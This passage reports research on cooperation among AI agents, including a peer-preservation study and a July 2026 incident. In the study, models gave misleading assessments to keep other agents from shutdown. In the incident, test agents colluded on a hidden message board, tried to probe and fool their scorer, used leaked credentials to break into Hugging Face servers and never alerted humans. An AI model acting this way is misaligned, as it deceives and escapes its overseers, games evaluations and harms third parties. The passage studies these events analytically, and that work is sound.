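Even a copy that cares only about its own result may have a reason to cooperate with another copy. Suppose A and B share a test machine for one round. As before, each gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both flood. If only one floods, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. A knows that B is a copy of the same model with a similar prompt. Whichever choice A makes, it expects B to make the same one with probability *m*.

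If A holds back, B also holds back with probability *m*, so A can expect 3*m*. If A floods, B also floods with probability *m*, so A can expect *m* + 5(1 − *m*), or 5 − 4*m*. Holding back has the higher expected payoff when

3*m* > 5 − 4*m*, which means *m* > 5/7

This is about 71%. If the chance of a match is 90%, A can expect 2.7 from holding back and 1.4 from flooding.

In this calculation, A treats its own choice as evidence of what B will do, as in evidential decision theory. According to causal decision theory, A should count only the effects of its choice. A can't affect B's choice, so it should assign one probability *p* to B holding back and use it for both options. A then expects 3*p* from holding back and 1 + 4*p* from flooding. Flooding is better by 1 + *p* whatever *p* is, even if B is a perfect copy.

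Supporters of causal decision theory can argue that by cooperating, A gives up a guaranteed gain in exchange for evidence that B will cooperate, without improving anything. Supporters of evidential decision theory can reply that copies that reason this way predictably get 1 each, while copies that cooperate get 3 each. Philosophers still disagree about which argument a rational agent should follow.

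Both sides can agree that a high rate of matching choices isn't enough to justify holding back. Suppose each copy holds back 95% of the time and floods the rest of the time because of independent random slips. The two copies match in about 90% of rounds, far above the threshold. But B holds back 95% of the time whatever A does, so A can expect 2.85 from holding back and 4.8 from flooding. To have a reason to hold back, A must learn something new about B from its own choice. This matters for language models because they choose their words partly at random, and two copies with different prompts may reason differently.

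The writer Douglas Hofstadter argued in 1983 that rational players should cooperate even if all they share is their rationality. If the problem has one correct answer, all rational players will reach it, so each should choose the answer that is best if everyone gives it. He called players who reason like this superrational. To test the idea, he invited 20 friends to play one round of a prisoner's dilemma. Each friend made a single choice, which counted against all 19 others. The payoffs were the same as those above, in dollars. Fourteen defected and six cooperated, so each defector earned $43 and each cooperator $15. If all had cooperated, each would have earned $57.

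Hofstadter's friends had good reason to doubt that the others would reason as he did. Even if players are sure to give the same answer, that answer may be to defect. Superrationality leads them to cooperate only if they also accept that they should choose as if choosing for everyone, which supporters of causal decision theory deny. Reasoning this way with strangers is also risky, because a player who only appears superrational can defect and take the payoff of 5.

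### Programs that read each other

The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed in *Program Equilibrium* (2004) that cooperation can be an equilibrium without players treating their choices as evidence. Each player submits a program that will play on its behalf, and the programs can read each other's code. Suppose A submits a program that holds back if the other program is identical to it and floods otherwise.

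If B submits the same program as A, both get 3. If B submits anything else, A's program floods and B gets at most 1, so B has no reason to change its program. This also holds under causal decision theory, because changing B's code causes A's program to act differently.

One weakness is that the rule requires identical text. If B's program behaves the same way but contains an extra space, both programs flood. Caspar Oesterheld (2019) proposed a more flexible program. It holds back outright with a small probability, and otherwise simulates how the other program would respond to it and does the same. The small probability prevents two such programs from simulating each other forever. A second weakness remains, because two programs that always flood are also in equilibrium.

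The players must also be sure that the code they read is the code that will run. Language-model agents usually can't inspect each other's weights or prompts, and even if they could, they couldn't easily predict what an agent will do from billions of weights. An agent could send a message claiming to be a copy of the recipient, but an agent that wants to exploit the recipient could send the same message. An operator who controls all the agents could confirm which model and instructions each one has. This would bring the agents closer to Tennenholtz's conditions, but they would still need a reason to make their cooperation depend on that information.

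### Alike without cooperating

Copies of a model can behave very similarly and still get in each other's way. When Anthropic had agents based on one model start building a game at the same time, 18 of 30 created a branch (a separate line of work on the code) with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". The name was sensible, but none of them allowed for the others choosing it too.

In another test, Anthropic asked a group of agents to work together and each create something impressive. More than half built either a ray tracer (a program that calculates realistic images) or a compiler that can translate its own code. Although the agents could talk to each other, those with similar projects ran into similar failures. A group that needs a range of ideas benefits much less from extra members if everyone tries the same thing.

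The clearest contrast with superrationality is Anthropic's repeated prisoner's dilemma, where all the agents settled on the same strategy and defected. Their choices matched, as Hofstadter would have wanted, but defecting together lowered everyone's reward. Anthropic doesn't say how many games it ran or how the agents reasoned, so the result doesn't show how often copies fail this way.

A match rate from one kind of decision is also weak evidence about the match rate in another. If 18 of 30 agents choose the same name, two agents picked at random have at least a 35% chance of matching, which is high when almost any name is possible. In the stag hunt where four of eight copies chose stag, the chance was 43%, which is lower than the 50% chance that two coin flips match. Both figures are well below 5/7, though neither comes from a prisoner's dilemma.

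Anthropic expects agents in real use to behave less alike, because they will have different histories and often run on different models. When many copies of a model do face the same situation, they can all make the same bad decision. Their similarity could also lead many of them to refuse a harmful request.

### Models that protect other models

In April 2026, researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz reported in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* that models sometimes protect other models from shutdown without being asked to. They tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The models had ordinary tasks, such as assessing another AI agent's work, and learned about their past dealings with that agent. All eight sometimes departed from their instructions in ways that kept the other agent running, for example by giving misleading assessments. They did so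 even for agents they recognised as uncooperative, but more often for cooperative ones, with rates of up to 99% in some conditions.

The models did not need anything from the other agents to finish their tasks, so dependence doesn't explain the result. A habit of returning past favours might explain it, since a better history with the other agent led to more protection. Dawn Song, who led the research, told Fortune (*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, 2026) that the prompt never mentioned protecting the other agent, and that the models learned about the relationship from documents in the test environment.

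According to Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders*, some critics argued that the models may have recognised a simulation, and that the findings may reflect the structure of the experiment more than any cooperation among AI systems. Placing a record of a trusting relationship next to a decision about shutdown could signal to a model that the relationship should matter. Another explanation, from John Dickerson of Mozilla.ai, is that models learn from human writing, and people tend to protect others. The paper's co-author Yujin Potter replied that the name "peer-preservation" describes an outcome and that the researchers never claimed the models had a motive to protect their peers.

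An independent replication, *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, mostly found the same pattern in five of the models, though the rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original by more than 20 percentage points. The replication also replaced the AI agent with a human employee who would lose their job after a bad assessment. Across the four models in this test, protection did not differ significantly between AI agents and people. This result is evidence against a special loyalty to other AI systems, and it fits Dickerson's explanation better than any account based on shared weights.

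## Whether agents can organise joint work

Agents that are willing to help each other can still cooperate badly. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) attributes many such failures to agents being unreliable, which it calls "failing incompetently". Agents can also "fail competently" by pursuing their own goals in ways that cause problems for the whole system. Contracts and reputations can give an unwilling agent a reason to cooperate, but they do little for a willing agent that lacks the skill.

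Joint work requires agents to find partners, divide the task, share what they know, merge their results and decide which reports to believe. In most experiments, researchers tell the agents who their partners are, so there is much less evidence on how well agents find partners than on how well they do the rest.

### Two agents, two features

One way to measure how well agents work together is to give the same job to one agent and to two. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) does this with 652 programming tasks, each of which involves adding two features to the same open-source program. Most of the features affect overlapping code, but the researchers wrote solutions that combine them, so they knew the features were compatible. In the cooperative version, each agent writes one feature on its own machine. The agents can message each other at any time but can't see each other's code.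 Software then merges the two versions and tests both features. If the versions can't be merged, both agents fail, so neither gains by ignoring the other.

Pairs of agents based on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, two leading models of late 2025, succeeded in only 25% of tasks. A single agent that wrote both features succeeded about twice as often. In a smaller test with 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some decline is expected because each extra agent adds a part that can fail. If that were the only cause, and each part failed independently, success would have fallen to about 57% with three agents and 47% with four. The larger drop suggests that extra agents also made the others' work harder.

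Some models spent as much as 20% of their steps on messages. Messaging reduced merge conflicts, in which two versions change the same lines in different ways, but it made no significant difference to success. The agents could agree on where each would edit without agreeing on what the code should do. In one case, two agents divided up the lines correctly but never discussed the values their code would use. Conflicts occurred in 29.4% of cases when an agent sent a plan in the first turn, compared with 51.5% otherwise, and the difference held at almost every level of difficulty.

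Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed attempts to find the causes. In 42%, one agent had clearly explained what it was doing, but the other acted as if that work wasn't happening. In 32%, an agent broke a promise, for example by reporting that it had added a piece of code that turned out to be missing. In the other 26%, communication broke down, as when an agent never answered a direct question. The agents in these tasks had nothing to gain from breaking a promise, even though it looks like defection from the outside, because the missing code could make both of them fail.

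The successful pairs made commitments specific enough to rely on. They named exact line ranges, confirmed with each other who would do what, or had one agent offer the other a choice between two complete plans. Agents rarely did this, and nobody had prompted them to.

Some failures of agent teams come from how developers set them up rather than how the agents deal with each other. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examined seven popular systems for running teams of agents on more than 200 tasks and identified 14 types of failure in three groups: badly specified tasks and roles, agents working at cross purposes, and poor checking of the result. Failure rates ranged from 41% to 86.7%, but these rates are out of date because the models were older ones such as GPT-4o. Developers can still specify roles badly or leave out a final check, and better teamwork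 among the agents would only partly make up for these mistakes.

### Why some tasks split well

Extra agents can speed up only the part of a job that they can do at the same time. Suppose a job takes one agent ten hours, and nine of those hours consist of separate pieces that different agents could do. Five agents then need 1 + 9/5 = 2.8 hours, so they finish about 3.6 times as fast. If only two hours can be split, they need 8 + 2/5 = 8.4 hours and finish only 1.2 times as fast. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If *p* is the share of the work that can be split and *n* is the number of agents, then

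speedup = 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*n*)

| Share of the work that can be split | Speedup with 5 agents | Limit with any number of agents |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.6 | 10 |
| 50% | 1.7 | 2 |
| 20% | 1.2 | 1.25 |

The formula assumes that dividing the work takes no time, so it gives an upper limit. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, tested it on teams of one to five copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2. The researchers gave each team 20 small programming tasks and assigned them to agents in advance. In one version, 18 of the tasks were independent, and in another, 16 depended on each other. As the formula predicts, teams gained the most speed with the independent tasks and very little with the dependent ones, where they worked 1.13 times as fast as a single agent on average but used 5.83 times as many tokens (the pieces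 of text that a model reads and writes).

Splitting a task among agents also affects whether they solve it. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, using the same tools and matched computing budgets. In the first kind, a coordinator directed the other agents. In the second, the agents talked as equals, and the third combined both arrangements. In the fourth, the agents worked separately and a program joined their answers. The table compares the teams' average success with that of single agents, from the worst kind of team to the best.

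| Task | Change compared with a single agent |
|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% to +81% |
| Everyday business tasks | −11% to +6% |
| Research on the web | −35% to +9% |
| Work on a computer's command line | −19% to +2% |
| Software repair | −15% to −2% |
| Making objects in Minecraft | −70% to −39% |

The average change over all tasks and teams was −0.3%, so a team was about as likely to hurt performance as to improve it. In the financial tasks, average success rose from 34.9% for single agents to 63.1% for teams with a coordinator. One agent in a team could study news and regulation, another the company's filings and a third its operations, while the coordinator combined their findings. A single agent had to do these one after another and didn't study any of them in enough depth.

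In Minecraft, by contrast, a single agent could make a stone wall in three steps, by looking up the recipe, putting the stone in place and making the wall. A team with a coordinator assigned one agent to research the recipe, which takes little time, and another to check the supplies, which every agent could already see. Only the third agent did anything necessary. The team also used part of its fixed budget on messages, which left less for planning. Kim and colleagues gave the Minecraft and financial tasks almost the same complexity score, so complexity alone doesn't explain why teams did so well on the financial task and so badly in Minecraft. The tasks differed in how well the work could be divided.

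Teams also tended to do worse than single agents on tasks that single agents already solved more than about 45% of the time. As models improve, teams could become less useful for many of today's tasks, though people will also give agents harder ones. The 45% figure is only a rough guide, because the statistical model behind it explained just 37% of the variation in results the researchers had held back to test it.

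*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) offers another reason why teams can do worse. Suppose agent A reads a document *X* and sends agent B a message *M* about it, and B has to work out the answer *Y*. If *M* is based only on *X*, it can't contain more information about *Y* than *X* does:

I(*Y*; *M*) ≤ I(*Y*; *X*)

When one agent summarises information for another, the summary usually leaves something out, and the first agent may not know which detail the second will need. Experiments compared single agents with teams on questions that require several linked facts, giving both equal budgets for reasoning. Across three families of models, single agents did as well as teams or better.

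This argument holds only if one agent can read everything and use it well. If the documents are too long for one agent, even a poor summary is better than nothing. The equal-budget experiments also don't show that extra agents are useless when they add computing power. A company with a deadline may pay for six times as many tokens to finish three times as fast.

### Who does what, and whose work goes in

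Mieczkowski and colleagues repeated their experiment with teams that had to divide the work themselves. Teams with tasks assigned by the researchers were typically 1.36 times as fast as a single agent. Teams that organised themselves were typically slower than a single agent, at 0.88 times its speed. Their agents edited the same file at the same time, overwrote teammates' files, and started tasks before finishing the ones they depended on. These teams failed a median of 19 tests during the work, compared with 4 for teams with assigned tasks.

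Agents that organised themselves also spent more time talking. In a team of *n* agents, there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs that may need to coordinate, which is 10 pairs for five agents and 3,160 for 80. If everyone deals only with a coordinator, the number of links grows in proportion to the number of agents. However, agents that organised themselves spent less time waiting for their slowest teammate, because others could take over its unfinished tasks.

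In August 2026, Anthropic tested much larger groups, giving 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game that people could play in a web browser. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and the group shared a forum and a code repository. Agents added to the game by submitting changes, which had to be merged into the main version. Anthropic measured what share of these changes the groups merged and how much agents worked on files that others had also written.

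With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the share of proposed changes that were merged fell steeply as groups grew. Groups of 80 agents proposed 876 and 980 changes respectively but completed few of them. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 merged a high share of its changes while also working on shared files relatively often.

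Working in separate files is a sensible way for agents to avoid conflicts, since it splits one large job into smaller independent ones. But the parts of a game have to work together for the player, and owning a file doesn't make an agent responsible for that. All the games were bad, with controls that were hard to understand and speeds too fast or too slow for people. Anthropic partly attributes this to the models' poor taste in games. A high merge rate therefore shows only that the agents could combine their work, not that the games were good.

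Giving the groups more structure made little difference. In one version, the instructions named the teams to form, such as programmers, artists and testers. In another, one agent acted as chief executive and assigned the work. Mieczkowski and colleagues found that assigning tasks made teams faster, but they already knew which tasks depended on each other. An agent in charge of a new game has to work this out while the game keeps changing, which may explain the different results. Naming the teams also made it much easier for agents to find partners, so difficulty finding partners was probably not what held the groups back.

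### A search for software flaws

A search for software flaws is much easier to divide, because one agent's failure to find a flaw doesn't spoil another's work. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and told them all to look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. The agents reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided which were real and new. For comparison, Anthropic also had agents search assigned parts of the code without contact with each other.

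With Mythos Preview, the coordinating group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, or about 100,000 tokens per flaw. The independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million, or about 310,000 per flaw. But roughly half the flaws the group found were outside the core directories where the independent agents had to search. Anthropic says the two methods needed about the same number of tokens per flaw when it counted only flaws in the core directories.

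Much of the group's advantage therefore came from its freedom to choose where to look. To measure the effect of communication, Anthropic would have had to give independent agents the same freedom but no forum. Coordination may still have helped, since the agents built tools for themselves and came to specialise in particular kinds of flaw. The model also mattered a great deal, as a group based on Opus 4.8 found only 41 flaws.

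The group found only 12 of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found, although it used more than four times as many tokens. A company that wants to find as many flaws as possible may do best to use both methods. Anthropic predicts that specialised, coordinating agents will eventually do better than independent ones.

### Facts that only one agent knows

Dividing a search creates a new problem because the information the group needs is spread among its members. Suppose four agents have to choose between two libraries, X and Y. All four know the same three facts in favour of X, and each knows a different fact in favour of Y. If the facts are equally important, every agent sees three reasons for X and one for Y, but together they have three for X and four for Y. They will choose correctly only if they share what the others don't know and give it enough weight.

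In what psychologists call a hidden profile, each member of a group has only some of the facts, and the group must pool them to see which option is best. Anthropic gave such problems to groups of four agents, which discussed job candidates, investments or properties and then voted. Over 400 trials per model, groups based on Mythos 5 gave most of their votes to the better option about 85% of the time, compared with 17–36% for groups based on the other models. A single agent that had all the facts was right nearly every time, so the agents could reason well enough to find the answer.

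If the four agents had each voted by coin toss, at least three would have chosen the better option about 31% of the time. Most of the models' groups therefore got little or no benefit from the discussion, and some did worse than chance because the facts everyone knew pointed to the wrong option. Human groups have the same trouble. Members keep discussing what everyone already knows, and someone with a fact that could change the decision either doesn't mention it or gives up once the others seem to agree.

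Agents also need to recognise when a source is wrong. In another experiment, Anthropic had an agent make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, based on reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. Nobody warned the agent that a scout might be unreliable, but the reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report.

As the dishonest scout lied more often, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to about 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. Newer models generally came closer to the best possible result. The weaker models missed a simple rule, which is to trust every scout at first and then ignore any whose report two others contradict. This rule works only if the honest scouts outnumber the liars and report on some of the same things. Several copies of one model that repeat the same mistake could outvote an honest scout.

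Making agents generally more trusting would help in the vote but hurt with the dishonest scout. Khatua and colleagues suspect that their pairs of programming agents suffered from too little trust. Models learn in training to ask for evidence, but an agent on a separate machine can't check whether its partner has added the code it describes. The researchers propose making claims easier to check, for example by having agents paste the relevant code into their messages. The partner can then believe a message based on its contents, without trusting the sender more.

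### Do cooperation games predict teamwork?

If willingness and ability both matter, a model's choices in short games may be a poor guide to how well it works in a team. Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (April 2026) tested this in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, using 41 openly available models of up to 70 billion parameters. Each model played six games in two groups of five players. Copies of the model then formed four small teams that analysed scientific data and wrote a report, with later teams relying on the work of earlier ones. All four teams drew on one shared budget for their tokens.

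Another language model judged the quality of the reports and whether they were complete and contained the correct findings. Kumar and colleagues then looked for links between behaviour in the games and the reports, after allowing for model size and scores on general ability tests.

| In the games, the model… | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took more from a shared pool to improve its own part of a joint product | Lower | Lower | Lower |
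| Made more effort when the least effort by anyone set the result | Higher | Lower | Lower |
| Took more from a common resource | Lower | Higher | No clear link |
| Took more from a common resource when others could punish it | Higher | Lower | Higher |
| Gave more to prevent a shared loss | Slightly higher | Higher | Lower |
| Gave more to its own group | Lower | Higher | Lower |

The results are more mixed than Kumar and colleagues' conclusion that the games reliably predict performance in the scientific tasks. Only one kind of behaviour had the same link with all three outcomes, and models that gave more to their own group wrote less accurate and less complete reports. The researchers ran 17,388 simulations of the scientific work, but each model's game behaviour was the same in all of its simulations, so the comparison rests on only 41 different profiles. They describe the links as predictive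 and don't claim that cooperativeness caused better reports.

Even the most consistent result is hard to read as willingness to cooperate. In that game, players had to take something from the pool to do their part. The joint product succeeded if all ten took 6 units each but failed if they all took 5. Taking more than 6 wasted shared resources, while taking less could ruin the result for everyone. A low average could therefore come from restraint or from failing to work out how much the job required.

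In the games, asking agents to think about what others believed and wanted moved their play closer to what was best for everyone. In the scientific work, the same kind of prompt made reports slightly more complete but had no clear effect on accuracy or quality. Kumar and colleagues recommend the games as a quick way to screen models, since playing all six once takes about a minute and a half. But one run of the scientific task takes only about ten minutes, so a developer who wants to know how well a model works in a team could test it on that task directly.

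## July 2026: agents with unsolvable tasks join forces

In July 2026, agents in a cybersecurity test at OpenAI began to work together, although OpenAI had given each its own task and meant to keep them apart. Many had unsolvable tasks, so they all needed another way to pass. About 1,200 of them used a shared message board, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

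Most of the public evidence comes from two reports that appeared on August 26. One is a technical report by OpenAI. Greenblatt, of the research group Redwood Research, wrote the other with Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. OpenAI gave the three investigators access to over 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, which record what an agent did and the reasoning it wrote. They couldn't read all of this in six days, so agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, did most of the analysis. The investigators found that these agents made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. They warn that the analysis may make the July agents look better coordinated than they were.

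### Stuck agents find each other

The test, called ExploitGym, gives each agent a program with a known security flaw. The agent has to use that flaw to obtain a secret piece of data, the flag, and is told that it will fail if it gets the flag any other way. From July 7, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, some with enough compute to run for days.

Some tasks are impossible because the flaw doesn't lead to the flag. The test's developers estimate that this is true of 30–40% of the programs. OpenAI instead counted the tasks for which no model had ever produced a correct answer, and found 198 of 898, or 22%. The two figures may differ because OpenAI's count leaves out an impossible task once any agent gets the right flag by cheating. Some of the 198 tasks may also be solvable but very hard.

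Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% were among these 198 never-solved tasks. This means a never-solved task was about 47 times as likely to come up on the board as any other task. The 93% is a share of tasks, not messages, so the share of messages about never-solved tasks may differ.

Agents with unsolvable tasks had more reason to want help, but they were also more likely to find the board, because they kept exploring their surroundings for another way to pass. OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to take part. Most agents never used the board. If OpenAI started at least 20,000 agents, the 1,200 that used it were at most 6% of them. The transcripts cover only agents that used the board, so they can't show how likely a stuck agent is to cooperate in general.

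About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI used only internally, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained the research model for abilities including persistence and collaboration among agents.

### From a request for help to a division of labour

All the agents could install software from the same internal store. Late on July 8, an agent that had named itself PHASEONE10841 after its task concluded that the task was impossible. It had noticed traces of other agents in the store, so it left a message there asking for ideas. It didn't know who could help, which would have stopped it at the first stage of Wooldridge and Jennings's model, but an open request was enough to get others to respond. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. One of them wrote in its reasoning, "We've found other agents!"

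Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read the research paper about ExploitGym and believed the scorer would also check their transcripts to see how they had obtained the flag. According to Greenblatt, Wijk and Cotra, OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so any agent could have passed by submitting the flag. Instead, the agents spent days on a problem that did not exist. They couldn't easily discover the mistake, because an agent stopped running once it submitted its answer and never learned the result.

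The agents started with parallel goals, but now they also had a shared task need, a general way to make a flag look legitimate. As in the earlier example of a shared finding, one discovery could help them all. Agents with the same task had even more in common, and some formed teams to solve it or cheat on it.

About ten hours after the first message, a new agent arrived with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger budget. PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of notes, and the new agent skipped the work that the notes described as done. It then became the board's main coordinator. While it was active, it sent about 10% of all assignments, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work on to others. Of 30 agents picked at random, nine had received work that originated with this coordinator. It had no authority over the other agents and no way to pay them.

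The investigators sorted the messages by the words agents put at the start of them. The table shows the counts for July 7–13.

| Kind of message | Number |
|---|---|
| Information and ideas, including replies | 37,386 |
| Questions and requests | 19,261 |
| Results and offers | 6,716 |
| Files | 5,161 |
| Coordination, such as plans, claims on a task and vetoes | 3,810 |
| Automatic logs | 3,115 |

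About 5% of the messages served mainly to coordinate, which is low for a group of this size. But word patterns are a crude way to identify such messages, since an agent can also propose a plan in a reply.

### Holds, vetoes and signatures

The agents developed rules for shared work as they went along. An agent could claim ownership of something, ask others to hold off, or veto a plan. In one case, a team had prepared a file that only its owner was supposed to write. The file disappeared and the owner didn't answer. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to break the rule, so it looked up how long another agent had waited in a similar situation. It announced a countdown and replaced the file when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate.

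The rules didn't always work. One agent proposed a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, too little time for anyone to answer. Another found that someone had overwritten its work despite its request to hold off. It suspected that whoever did it was, in the investigators' paraphrase, "reckless or malign".

Useful conventions could also take time to spread. One agent created a personal mailbox on July 9, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent had the same idea, apparently on its own, because the main message list had grown too long. That agent's mailbox received messages, and other agents copied the convention the next day.

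On July 13, an agent accidentally posted under another agent's name and triggered an unwanted response. Some agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically, which lets a reader check that two messages come from the same sender. By the end of the day, 19 agents had published the keys for checking their signatures and had sent 429 signed messages. Signatures like these let agents with changeable names build a reputation, but they don't prove that the sender is trustworthy or right. At least one agent appears to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

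The investigators believe the group reached some technical milestones that no single agent of similar ability could have reached, even with a long run. But during the study period, the agents never found the general method they were looking for, and the investigators couldn't tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

Sharing was so easy that bad guesses spread along with good findings, but the group could also correct them. In one project, the agents wanted to know when their machines would next crash and return to an earlier state. On little evidence, one agent announced a pattern and told a team to prepare for the next wave of crashes. The prediction was wrong, and others quickly debunked it. Later, another agent predicted a wave and persuaded others to speed up their plans, but the wave didn't come. The agents then built an automatic system to record the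 crashes, which seems to have revealed a minor detail of how the crashes worked.

### Agents that risked their own task

Some research put the agent doing it at risk. The scorer started only after an agent had submitted its answer and stopped running, so no agent could observe it for its own benefit. An agent called 49903 proposed that agents near the end of their budget set up a way for information about the scorer to reach the board after they stopped. A mistake in the setup could interfere with the agent's scoring and make it fail. One agent took part anyway, reasoning that the information was "not useful to us, but shared pool".

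Most of these attempts failed or set off false alarms. A few confirmed that the scorer had run, and one agent, with technical help from several others, sent back the beginning of the command that started the scorer. But 49903 itself deleted its experiment minutes before submitting, because it estimated a risk of more than 10% that the experiment would spoil its result and saw little to gain.

Other agents took larger risks. One agent, which had little budget left, agreed to try to make its machine crash and recover so the others could learn what caused such crashes. It never reported back, and its transcript ends right after the attempt. Within about ten minutes, other agents declared the damage permanent and warned everyone not to repeat the test.

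The main coordinator also told some long-running agents to recruit volunteers, preferably ones with little budget left. Recruiters could be insistent. One agent promised to take part in an experiment that would almost certainly make it fail, then tried to delay for two hours. Another told it that it had nothing left to lose, that the result would help hundreds of others, and that it should keep its word. The first agent wrote that its "gut says don't throw away" the rest of its budget, but that "continuity and fairness says go". It seems to have decided to go ahead, though the investigators could not confirm that it did.

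Many volunteers had seen the flag and expected the scorer to disqualify them, which makes their choice easier to explain. Suppose an agent thinks it has a 5% chance of passing and that the experiment would raise the chances of 300 others by one percentage point each. By volunteering, it gives up an expected 0.05 passes and the others gain 3. By Roberts's condition, it should volunteer if its stake in each of the others is above 0.05/3, or about 1.7%. An agent with a 50% chance of passing would need a stake of about 17%. The recruiters therefore had good reason to look for agents with little to lose. But an agent with no stake in the others would not volunteer even at 5%, so self-interest alone doesn't explain these experiments.

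### Why agents joined the attack

On July 9, PHASEONE10841 suggested that datasets on Hugging Face might contain useful records from a similar test. The next day, an agent called 38148C found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online, and posted them on the board. Early on July 11, it found a way to read files on the company's servers. After another agent reproduced the result, participation rose rapidly from about 20% of the agents on the board to over 90%, though some may have taken part only briefly.

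According to OpenAI, agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The agents colluded against Hugging Face, contrary to OpenAI's instructions. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes their actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks.

To find out why agents joined, Greenblatt, Wijk and Cotra had an AI model examine the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model found an average of between three and four reasons per agent.

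| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping peers, strengthening the group or reciprocity | 21 |

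Nearly all the agents mentioned something they needed for their own task, while only a fifth mentioned helping others. But information about the scorer would help the whole group, so the 97 agents may not have acted only for themselves. The last row combines goodwill with returning favours, so it doesn't measure either one separately. The investigators also had no time to check the model's labels in detail.

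An agent's written reasoning is an imperfect guide to its motives, because the agent can act out of a habit it never puts into words or give a reason that doesn't affect what it does. Many of the agents also had no clear idea how the attack would help them. The agent that became the attack's chief coordinator hoped to find records of earlier attempts and to "help broader ecosystem".

Around 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, including all of the attack's main coordinators. The investigators don't know why, but they think some outside process ended the runs. Activity on the board then fell sharply. The loss of the coordinators may not be the only reason, because the agents had also found little on Hugging Face that helped them with the scorer.

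### Doubts, one refusal and one veto

Many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. One agent refused to take part after concluding that another agent's uploads were malicious. Another could have deleted or restarted Hugging Face's machines and decided not to, but it kept using credentials it had no right to.

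The board's rules prevented one harmful act. An agent that had gained access to an email account considered writing to the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and it asked the other agents for "CONSENT or VETO". Agent 38148C vetoed the plan as social engineering, which means manipulating people to get into a system, and the first agent obeyed. 38148C was apparently the same agent that had found the credentials and opened the way into Hugging Face's servers, so it objected to deceiving a person while it was helping to break into a company.

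A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did. Some reasoned that reporting wasn't their task or that they had no way to do it, though they didn't look for one. Others reported problems to the message board instead, as if the group were the proper authority.

### Weighing the explanations

The shared need best explains what the agents worked on and why the board grew. Stuck agents were greatly over-represented, and most of the joint projects aimed at a method that would help everyone. A stuck agent with days of budget left also loses very little by working for the group, whereas an agent that can solve its task loses progress. The incident is therefore weaker evidence of how agents behave when helping others would mean giving up a good chance of solving their own tasks.

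A shared need should also have led agents to free-ride by leaving the search to others. Greenblatt, Wijk and Cotra did not notice agents doing this, although agents did prefer work that also helped with their own task. None of the researchers' twelve searches of the full set of transcripts was designed to find free-riding, so they could have missed it. But many agents clearly did work that gained them nothing. Some developed tools for another agent's task that were no use for their own.

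Reciprocity explains little of this cooperation. The investigators found only a few explicit trades. In one, two agents agreed to watch over each other's prepared files in case either crashed. Most agents shared what they knew without asking for anything in return. Agents that sent information to the board after they had stopped could not receive help in return, because they had no chance of another round. They may still have learned during training to help others, in situations where help was returned, and continued to do so when it no longer was.

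Training is a plausible source of this habit. OpenAI trains its leading models to work with other agents through an official messaging tool. The company believes some of them generalised from this and improvised their own channels when the tool wasn't available. On May 12, for example, an agent in training that lacked a file left a note in the shared software store asking any other agent to upload it. Others found such notes the next day and added their own. The research model behind most of the July attack was in training during this period.

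OpenAI also believes that training then reinforced the behaviour. In its made-up but typical example, an agent sends a message offering the answer to question 12 and asking for the answer to question 19. If the agent gets the answer it needs and scores well, training strengthens the offer as well as the request, even if the reward depends only on the agent's own result. OpenAI reviewed one of the model's training runs and found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but the more serious kind, such as agents sharing data they weren't meant to, rose sharply.

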